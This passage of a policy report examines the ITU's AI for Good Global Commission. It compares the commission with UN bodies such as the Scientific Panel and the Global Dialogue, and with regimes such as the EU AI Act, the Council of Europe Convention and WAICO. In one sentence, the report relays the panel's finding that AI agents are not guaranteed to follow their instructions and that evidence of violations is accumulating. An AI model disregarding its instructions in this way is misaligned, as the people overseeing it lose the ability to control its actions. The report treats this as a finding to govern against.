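Suppose the commission called for every *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, to undergo safety testing before release. OpenAI is a useful company to follow through the example because it has its headquarters in the United States, and neither the company nor the US government has a seat on the commission. If no existing law already required the tests, the most direct route to a legal duty would have four steps:

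1. **The commission agrees on a text.** Without a published voting rule, it is unclear whether a single commissioner could block it. Publishing the call places no duty on anyone.
2. **A member of Congress introduces a bill.** The bill has to define a frontier model and a release. It also has to settle who runs the tests and whether a model that fails can still go on sale.
3. **Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.** If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each house can override the veto.
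4. **The law takes effect.** A federal agency may first have to write detailed rules on the tests. OpenAI must comply from the date that the law or those rules set.

The legal duty comes entirely from the third step. Congress could pass the same law if the commission had never met, or reject the bill even if all 44 commissioners supported it. A US state such as California could also pass its own law for companies that do business there. The same would be true for Anthropic, even though it has a seat on the commission.

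Governments could instead negotiate a treaty on testing, which would take longer. The US president would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before ratifying it. Ratification would bind the United States towards the other parties, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law before OpenAI had to test anything. Countries give treaties domestic effect in different ways. Hungary, for example, reproduced the text of the ITU Constitution in an act of parliament, njt.hu's *2011. évi XLV. törvény* (2011).

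For comparison, delegates could change the radio rules at the next World Radiocommunication Conference, which is due at the end of 2027 and which the ITU has been preparing to hold in Shanghai. They might, for example, lower the permitted strength of satellite signals in one frequency band to protect another service. Technical and regulatory studies would come first, according to ITU's *Administrative Regulations*. The delegates would then negotiate and sign a revision of the Radio Regulations, and the United States would either notify its consent or apply the new limit provisionally under the 36-month rule.

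The conference's new limit would bind a US satellite operator only once the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses commercial users of radio frequencies in the United States, had put it into its rules or licences. In both examples, then, a national authority places the duty on the company. But once the United States has accepted the radio revision, Article 6 obliges it to take that step, whereas it has no duty to act on a call from the AI for Good commission.

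Governments have also already settled many of the hard questions for the radio system, including which conference may change the rules, who can vote and how a state gives its consent. A treaty on AI testing would have to settle all of these while its parties still disagreed about what counts as a frontier model.

### Binding and enforceable rules

A rule can be binding without an effective penalty. The only automatic penalty for member states in the ITU Constitution is the loss of voting rights, which applies when a state's unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two years. A state that breaks the Radio Regulations keeps its vote, though other states can inform one another of the infringement under Article 39 and try to settle the dispute through negotiation or arbitration under Article 56. A separate protocol makes dispute settlement compulsory only between the states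 that have joined it.

The Constitution has other gaps. Article 48 leaves member states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, although these must, as far as possible, follow the rules on preventing harmful interference. A state can also leave the ITU on one year's notice.

Abbott and colleagues argue that such rules can still be law, noting that virtually no international institution would qualify if law required a sovereign who could force everyone to obey. A breach of a binding rule still has legal consequences. The injured state can demand compensation or an apology, and it can take proportionate measures in return, such as withdrawing a trade concession. If a government ignores a call from the commission, no other state gains such a legal claim.

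States and operators also have practical reasons to follow radio rules, since an operator that ignores agreed frequencies may suffer interference as well as cause it. Safety testing lacks this advantage, because a developer that spends months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that releases one sooner. A binding rule on testing would probably need closer monitoring and stronger penalties than a rule on frequencies, and turning the commission's call into a treaty without them might change little.

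Breaking a voluntary promise can have consequences. In November 2026, ITU announced the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, launched with the presidency of the COP31 climate conference (ITU, 2026). Signatories commit to "measurable actions" to reduce AI's effect on the climate. A company that signed and did nothing would not be breaking a treaty, but it could lose the trust of customers or investors who cared about the promise.

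National law can also penalize a company for breaking a public promise. If OpenAI accepted the commission's call, advertised that it tested every model, and then released one untested, US regulators could pursue it for deceiving consumers. The company could avoid that risk by not making the promise.

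## What does the commission add to the UN's other AI bodies?

Like every other UN body devoted to AI, the commission cannot make binding rules. Since 2021, governments have used the UN to adopt principles on AI, appoint a panel of scientists and open a forum for every member state. None of this obliges a company to test a model or a government to pass a law. The commission differs from the other bodies because company executives hold most of its seats and the General Assembly did not ask for it.

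### The UN's work on AI before the commission

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, came first, when its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Governments don't have to follow its principles, but UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit any such recommendation to the competent national authorities and to report on what they did about it. No one is required to do either with the commission's calls to action.

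In October 2023 Secretary-General Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts who served in a personal capacity. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The experts also found poor coordination inside the UN, where many agencies dealt with parts of AI but no agency was responsible for all of it.

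The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office to coordinate the UN's efforts. It did not propose a commission of executives and heads of state, but it listed the ITU's AI for Good meeting as an existing venue that the dialogue could use. James Manyika of Google, now a member of the commission, co-chaired the advisory body.

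The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on *capacity-building*, which means helping countries get the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that included creating both the panel and the dialogue. They settled the details in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Like most Assembly resolutions, these texts only make recommendations to governments, though resolution 79/325 also directs the UN to set up the two bodies.

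The WSIS Forum, the annual meeting of the UN process on digital development, is older than all of these. The ITU, UNESCO and two other UN bodies run it, and AI is only one of its subjects. It appears near the end of the table because the General Assembly renewed its mandate in December 2025.

| Body or text | Created by | Members | Output | Duration | Binding on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | UNESCO member states | None (a text) | Ethical principles and policy advice | No end date | No, but states must report on it |
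| High-level Advisory Body (2023) | UN secretary-general | Experts in a personal capacity | Two reports | Ended in 2024 | No |
| Two AI resolutions (2024) | General Assembly | None (texts) | Recommendations to governments | No end date | No |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | General Assembly | None (a text) | Political commitments | Review due in the session that opens in September 2027 | No |
| Scientific Panel (2025) | General Assembly | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Annual report and shorter briefs | Three-year terms; Assembly may decide its future at the same review | No |
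| Global Dialogue (2025) | General Assembly | All UN member states, with other participants | Co-chairs' summary | Next session in May 2027; Assembly may decide its future at the same review | No |
| WSIS Forum (renewed 2025) | UN agencies, under the WSIS process | Open to governments, companies, civil society and experts | Discussions and plans for digital development | Through 2035 | No |
| The commission (2026) | ITU and the two co-chairs | 44 founding members, 27 of them from companies | Calls to action | No published end date | No |

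### Company seats

People from technology companies also take part in the other bodies, but on different terms. The Scientific Panel includes people with private-sector backgrounds, such as Silvio Savarese, who has led AI research at Salesforce. The Assembly required members to serve in a personal capacity and to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence. It also allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or employer. At the Global Dialogue and the WSIS Forum, companies are among hundreds of participating organisations.

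The commission, by contrast, gives executives their own seats, and its published documents contain no rule on conflicts of interest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the executives' seats as part of a trend of corporate leaders sitting with governments at international meetings, and says the commission has made this practice institutional.

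There is a reasonable argument for giving companies such a place. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that a few firms control most of the advanced systems, data and computing power. They want those firms to take an active part in the UN's discussions, since voluntary disclosure from outside is not enough. But they also warn that smaller states might have to negotiate with companies as well as with other governments, and they want companies to answer openly to the UN's wider membership. The commission gives companies seats without this accountability. Namibia's minister can question Microsoft's president at a commission meeting, but the roughly 185 governments without a seat have no comparable opportunity.

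### No General Assembly mandate

The commission's lack of an Assembly mandate is slightly less unusual. Guterres convened the Advisory Body on his own authority, and UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation without needing the Assembly's permission. But the Advisory Body closed after about a year, and governments agreed to UNESCO's text. Of the bodies in the table that still meet, only the commission has no public decision by member states behind it.

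This let the founders act quickly and freely. Governments agreed to create the Scientific Panel in September 2024, took 11 months to settle its terms, and appointed its members in February 2026. The commission met six days after announcing its members, though the ITU has not said how long the preparations took.

A mandate also gives governments some control over a body, however. The Assembly fixed the panel's size, how it selects members, how long they serve and when governments can reconsider the arrangement. The panel's co-chairs can be called before the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. Governments that dislike the commission's work have no equivalent procedure for changing its membership or closing it, and would have to put pressure on the ITU.

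### What the Scientific Panel found

The Scientific Panel's job is to assess evidence. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Another member, Sonia Livingstone, signed the open letter asking for civil society seats on the commission.

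The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a day before the commission's launch, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security, human rights and children. It excludes military uses because the Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI.

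The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) centres on an "evidence dilemma". Governments need good evidence before they make far-reaching decisions about AI, but the technology changes so quickly that the evidence may arrive too late. For example, one study found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel's members wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

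The panel also counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary promises by developers. It found that they were fragmented and concentrated at the level of individual companies, and that few came with any measurement of whether they worked. A call to action from the commission would be another such instrument, and nobody would measure its effect unless the commission arranged it.

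The members described a balanced approach as one that combines binding law with voluntary measures, but they did not tell governments which laws to pass. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs chose not to make recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel came closest to giving advice in a passage on international meetings. It named the AI for Good summit among several venues for discussion between developers, governments and scientists, called each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and concluded that more sustained processes were needed. It considered a UN platform open to every country one promising option.

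The commission only partly fits that description. Its standing membership and secretariat make it more sustained than a conference session, but its members meet once a year, and it leaves out most countries and independent scientists.

### The first Global Dialogue

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026. Over 3,000 people took part, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All 193 UN member states could attend. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts the number of delegations at 163, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 states sat at the same table.

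The scientists presented their report, and participants then discussed four subjects: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's Roberto Viola stressed independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. Participants in the Dialogue thus had access to two of the major governments whose absence from the commission Carey had criticised.

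The Dialogue's formal product is a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. The co-chairs found what they called emerging convergence in four areas. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists these as AI's promise for development when countries weigh it against the risks, the need to close gaps in infrastructure and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for governments, companies and others to cooperate. These areas are broad enough for almost any government to accept, and the summary doesn't require anyone to act on them.

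The preparations revealed a sharper disagreement in the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisations and individuals sent over six months. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported at the opening that governments were the only type of contributor to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Contributors chose to take part, so the submissions are not a representative survey, and a government that ranked capacity-building first may still want strong safety rules. But the difference makes sense, because a government whose hospitals have no AI systems to regulate will probably want access and expertise before a testing regime.

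The commission leans towards the governments' order of priorities. Trust is one of its three focus areas, but Tanner and colleagues report that at its first meeting it described its priority as closing the gap for people who are offline. Groups that would put safety first but have no seat can do little to change this.

#### Will the Dialogue continue?

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly has appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. Their task is slightly harder than their predecessors', because the Assembly asked them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about which parts of AI governance deserve priority.

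The future of the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion among policy specialists on 23 July, where participants noted that the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, while the panel had three years. The UN General Assembly's resolution is less definite. The Assembly decided that the Dialogue would meet annually, but named a time and place only for 2026 and 2027. It left open whether both bodies should continue, and said it could decide when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, so governments can watch the second Dialogue before they decide.

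More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. Funding may be an obstacle. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget and that it relies on donations and existing staff. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the commission could outlast the only UN forum on AI governance that is open to every country.

### How much does the commission duplicate?

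The commission promises to complement the panel and the Dialogue. The simplest way to check that promise is to consider its three activities (convening, examining and advocating) one at a time.

The commission overlaps most with the UN's other AI bodies in its role of examining issues. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report had already covered several questions in the commission's strategic overview.

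| The commission's question | What the panel had already reported |
|---|---|
| What are the limits of large language models? | They produce fluent text more easily than accurate text, and users often mistake confidence for reliability |
| How can AI work in more languages? | Developers optimise models for a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages; over 1,000 more have the foundations for inclusion |
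| How does the concentration of computing power affect AI? | The United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent |
| Are workers ready? | Research does not yet support a clear conclusion about AI's effect on jobs |
| Does reliance on AI harm young people's judgment? | Evidence on autonomy is still emerging, but AI companions create risks of dependency and manipulation |

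The panel is better placed to answer these questions. Its members are specialists who must disclose their interests, while several of the commission's members sell the products in question. The commission could still contribute information that scientists struggle to get, such as company data on how people use AI or how often it fails. It has not announced any plan to publish such data.

The commission's role as a convener overlaps less with the UN's other AI bodies. The Global Dialogue also brings governments and companies together, but a minister among 3,000 participants is unlikely to have a long conversation with the head of NVIDIA. The commission is a small group that meets again the following year, when members can ask each other what has happened since.

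The ITU has added to the overlap among the UN's AI bodies. On 10 July 2025, it held an "AI Governance Dialogue" for ministers and other participants at its summit, according to ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). Less than seven weeks later, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first session alongside the ITU's next summit. The ITU launched the commission within days of that session. It already ran Partner2Connect, a coalition that collects pledges to expand internet access and passed its $100 billion target that same week in July 2026, ITU reported. If the commission gathers more pledges on internet access, it would largely duplicate Partner2Connect's work.

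The commission has the most room to contribute through advocacy. It can ask Google, MTN or the government of Togo to do a particular thing by a particular date. The General Assembly told the Scientific Panel not to prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue does not negotiate. Neither is set up to make such requests.

### From findings to practical steps

Munga proposes that the commission fill this gap by working out practical responses to the panel's findings. She notes that resolution 79/325 encourages UN specialised agencies, including the ITU, to take the panel's work into account. However, the passage concerns help with capacity-building and is addressed to the agencies, not to a group like the commission. It supports her proposal well for training or internet access, but less clearly for safety rules.

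The panel's example of Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, shows how this could work. Machine translation into Tigrinya has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. The panel's members concluded that AI systems aren't ready for high-stakes use unless developers have adapted and tested them for the language and setting, but they could not go on to say who should pay for the testing.

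The commission could ask Google and Microsoft, which both offer translation tools, to test medical translation in a list of neglected languages by a set date, and ask health ministries not to use tools that failed. Both companies have seats, so their executives would have to agree or refuse in front of the other members. But neither Ethiopia nor Eritrea is on the commission, so someone would have to persuade their health ministries separately.

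The panel's findings on AI agents would be harder to treat in the same way. Practical steps might include delaying a product or letting outsiders inspect it. The companies that would bear the cost would help write the call, so it could easily be weaker than the evidence warrants.

### The case against another forum

Camelli and de Mooij count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025. They argue that scattered efforts raise costs, leave loopholes and weaken public trust. They propose a single roadmap that governments would negotiate through the Global Dialogue. A submission on the Internet Governance Forum's website likewise calls for the Dialogue to connect existing forums, including AI for Good and the WSIS Forum, rather than create "parallel structures".

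Part of this argument does not apply to the commission. Conflicting regulations burden companies because they have to obey all of them, but nobody has to obey the commission. It creates other burdens, including demands on the attention of small governments, which, like small campaign groups, have little to spare. On 7 July 2026, the Global Dialogue, the WSIS Forum and the AI for Good summit were all in session in Geneva, and a government with two diplomats in the city could not have had someone at all three at once.

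The other drawback is that it becomes harder to tell who is responsible. Suppose nothing has changed a year after a call on medical translation. The scientists could say they had reported the problem, the Dialogue's co-chairs that they had noted it, and the commissioners that they had asked companies to fix it. All of them would be right, and none would have a duty to follow up. A company under criticism could also point to its seat on the commission as evidence that it was already cooperating with the UN.

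This is a good reason for the commission to narrow its work and make its calls more specific. If it left the panel to assess the evidence, tied each call to one of the panel's findings, and gave each call a named addressee and a date, it would fill a gap left by the General Assembly. The ITU could arrange this fairly easily because its staff run the commission's secretariat and serve in the panel's. The first meeting's general appeals for trust and access mostly repeated what the Dialogue's co-chairs had heard that week.

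The 2027 schedule suits Munga's proposal. The scientists are due to present their next annual report in New York in May, and they also plan a brief on which governance instruments work. If the AI for Good summit is in July again, the commissioners will have about two months to read the report before they meet.

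## Which international bodies outside the UN can bind anyone on AI?

The European Union (EU) has the strongest powers over AI of any international body. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces much of the EU's law, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models and order them to take a model off the European market. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, has written a treaty on AI, but it has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it. China has led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is also based on a treaty but has announced no power to regulate. Most other international arrangements on AI are voluntary.

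### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each government that joins must adopt or keep measures to make the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, and to protect democratic institutions. It must also:

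- give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain to an authority
- seek to ensure, where the context calls for it, that people know when they are dealing with AI instead of a human
- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, require tests before anyone first uses them
- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it thinks incompatible with human rights or democracy

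The drafters deliberately left governments wide discretion through phrases such as "where appropriate". Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a framework convention sets out broad principles and lets each state decide how to apply them. A 2020 preparatory study gave three reasons for choosing this form: detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the treaty is therefore high on obligation and low on precision.

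Stoyanova argues that abstract duties need not be weak, because governments have to apply them consistently with human rights law. Courts could make these duties more specific over time. But the European Court of Human Rights, the court most likely to do so, has jurisdiction only over Council of Europe members, so its rulings would not govern how the United States or Japan applies the Convention.

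#### Companies and national security

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the Convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Stoyanova found that the decision to regulate companies only indirectly came late in the drafting and reduced the protection the treaty offers.

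The United States could use the second option to ratify the Convention without passing any new law on AI companies. Tanner and colleagues report that a June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but rules out mandatory licensing. Other parties could object that a voluntary scheme does too little about the risks, but they would have to negotiate because the Convention does not set up a court to settle the dispute.

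Governments need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover defence at all. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. It does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). It therefore offers little help with the concentration of computing power, one of the questions the commission plans to examine.

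#### Why the Convention is not yet in force

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is the only party to have done so and is not a member state. Four more parties must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. Even if all four did so in December 2026, the Convention would not enter into force until April 2027.

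Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but neither China nor any African country. Of the eight governments on the commission, only Iceland has signed individually, although Estonia belongs to the EU, which has also signed. Rwanda cannot join yet, because a country that took no part in the drafting has to wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation that every party supports.

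Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) anticipated both problems in *Global AI governance*, warning that governments had been slow to ratify earlier Council of Europe treaties and that countries excluded from drafting them had sometimes refused to join and pressed for a UN treaty instead.

Once the Convention is in force, each party must report on its work to a conference of all the parties within two years. Each party must also give one or more independent national bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance. The Council of Europe text provides for no fines, and a government can leave on a little over three months' notice.

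### The EU AI Act

Unlike most treaties, the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly to companies in all 27 member states. If the commission called on OpenAI to test its most capable models, the Act would already require OpenAI to test any of them that it offered in the EU.

A *general-purpose model*, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

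For the first year the European Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now:

1. demand documents and information from a developer
2. evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary
3. require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk
4. restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled
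5. fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The two limits on fines are equal for a company with an annual turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than it earns in sales in a year. Companies can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

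These powers have gaps. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it does much less to regulate a dangerous model that a company builds but never releases.

Lawmakers can also postpone binding rules. A separate part of the Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to decide who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the EU deferred them by 16 months, which means December 2027. Transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine, went ahead on 2 August.

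The deferral also affects the Convention, a treaty on AI and human rights that only the EU has ratified. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the Convention's principles to companies through the AI Act, but it has postponed many of the rules it meant to use for this. This does not breach the Convention, which has not yet taken effect.

### Which AI developers do these rules reach?

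The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. That includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba when they offer their models there. Six of these eight companies have no seat on the AI for Good Global Commission, but an order from the European Commission would bind any of them.

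An order would still be easier to enforce against some developers than others. Google has offices, customers and revenue in Europe. A Chinese developer that lets anyone download its model may have none of these, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Any developer can also avoid the Act's duties for a model by keeping it out of Europe.

The Framework Convention does not bind any developer directly. If it enters into force, its effect on a company will depend on which governments have ratified it and what they have declared. Canada's ratification could matter for Cohere and Japan's for Sakana AI. US ratification would matter most because so many leading developers are based there. Chinese developers would come under it only through their business in other countries.

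### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, among others. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

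By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (NPC Standing Committee, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). China was the first member to ratify, and three days later its foreign ministry described the organisation as still being set up (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

A founding treaty can create an organisation with its own staff, budget and legal status without giving it any power over AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises the agreement as creating an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source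 software. Neither account mentions binding rules on AI, inspections or penalties. Members of an international organisation usually have to help pay for it, but that doesn't oblige them to test AI models.

WAICO may attract members for other reasons. The foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, presents it as a response to the absence of most poorer countries from the main AI initiatives. Mills also cites an estimate by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, that researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. A government in that position may care more about WAICO's help with equipment than about its legal powers.

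Kazakhstan and Togo, which each have a minister on the commission, have signed. If WAICO provides computing power or training, it will compete with the commission on access, where critics thought the commission was most likely to achieve something.

### Voluntary arrangements

The oldest of the main voluntary texts comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2019 its members adopted principles that call for AI to be fair, transparent, secure and accountable. Leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, then committed to principles drawn from the OECD's.

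The principles won such wide support partly because they are vague. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. When applying it to facial recognition, the EU moved towards a ban, while China allowed systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. The OECD's work has had more effect on legal drafting. Both the AI Act and the Framework Convention define an AI system much as the OECD does.

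The G7's Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023, addresses companies more directly. It produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under its reporting framework, companies answer standard questions about how they find and reduce risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Readers can compare companies but have to trust what each one reports about itself. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. But according to Tanner and colleagues, G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their summit in Évian a month later. They did call for AI products suited to children's ages and for joint action against AI-generated child abuse material.

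A separate series of AI summits started at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments issue declarations at these meetings, and at Seoul companies also made safety commitments. The host changes each time, and no permanent body checks whether anyone has kept a promise.

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, covers supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. Its declaration is not legally binding, but a signatory that ignores it may miss out on money and trade. The US State Department has offered grants of between $1 million and $50 million for related projects, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. The commission has announced no comparable fund.

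| Arrangement | Who makes the commitment | What they commit to | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention (binding, not yet in force) | Governments that ratify | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | Negotiation between governments |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Companies and public bodies, by law | Duties that depend on the model or its use | European Commission for general-purpose models, mainly national authorities for the rest | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
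| WAICO (treaty-based, being set up) | Member states | Cooperation on standards, access and skills | No checks announced | No penalties announced |
| OECD AI Principles (voluntary) | Governments that endorse them | Promote trustworthy AI | OECD follows national policies | Pressure from other governments |
| Hiroshima Process (voluntary) | G7 governments and participating companies | Follow a code of conduct and publish reports | Anyone who reads the reports | Damage to reputation |
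| AI summits (voluntary) | Governments and companies that sign | Varies by summit | No permanent body | Public criticism |
| Pax Silica (voluntary) | 24 signatories | Cooperate on supply chains | US State Department coordinates | Possible loss of funding or trade opportunities |

### One central body or many?

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a *regime complex*. Mistral, for example, must obey the AI Act, can choose to report under the Hiroshima Process, and can adopt standards from several technical bodies. None of these institutions can overrule the others. Kazakhstan has a seat on the commission and belongs to both the China-led WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica, so those two groups are not entirely separate either.

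Roberts and colleagues describe the regime complex for AI as weak because its institutions mostly work apart. They do not think this is always a problem, since diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have little need to coordinate with engineers writing standards for business software. The lack of coordination does more harm when several bodies work on the same issue. Four international organisations, including the ITU, have written AI standards, so a company can choose whichever standards suit it.

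#### The case for a central body

A single authority could set one standard, check compliance and end this shopping around. If governments created it through the UN, it would also have a mandate from nearly every country. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites.

Roberts and colleagues reply that AI changes too quickly and affects too many parts of life for a central body with a fixed mandate. The same agency would have to deal with biased hiring software, medical advice and cyberattacks, and would need unprecedented access to private companies. Those companies would have a strong commercial reason to try to control the agency.

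They add that AI does not depend on scarce physical materials in the way nuclear weapons do. This is their weakest point. The UN's Scientific Panel found the largest AI supercomputers concentrated in the United States and China, and the US government already restricts exports of advanced chips. Inspectors could probably keep track of large data centres, which would help with the most capable models but not with a biased hiring program that runs on an ordinary server.

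The IAEA's history gives some support to both sides. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A body that starts with little authority can therefore gain more later, as WAICO might. But governments agreed on how dangerous nuclear weapons were, and Roberts and colleagues saw no such agreement about AI.

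#### The case for many bodies

When many institutions govern AI, work can continue in one when it stalls in another. The EU can enforce the AI Act without waiting for other governments to ratify the Framework Convention. Roberts and colleagues point to climate policy, where governments turned to national, local and company pledges after failing to reach a strong global agreement in Copenhagen in 2009. They cite research finding that the boldest climate pledges were also the most credible, though they accept that countries compete more fiercely over AI.

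Governments and companies can make promises in several places and keep none of them. About 16 months after adopting UNESCO's AI recommendation, fewer than a quarter of the countries had worked with the agency on its policy tools. In 2020, Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had helped to found, because it concluded that the organisation had failed to change its corporate members' attitudes.

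Roberts and colleagues still prefer to strengthen the existing institutions by having them share more information, agree on who does what and set common goals with advice from an expert body. They suggested the OECD as a stopgap because they doubted that governments would create such a body at the UN. The General Assembly created one, the Scientific Panel, the following year.

As a middle course, governments could centralise only the tasks that need it, for example by giving one agency the power to inspect the largest data centres and leaving hiring software to national regulators. Roberts and colleagues consider a handful of specialised bodies more realistic than an IAEA for all of AI, but they expect governments to struggle to set up even those. Governments would find it harder to agree on an inspection agency than on the Scientific Panel, because they would have to let the agency into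 their own countries' data centres.

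## Why have governments not given a UN body binding power over AI?

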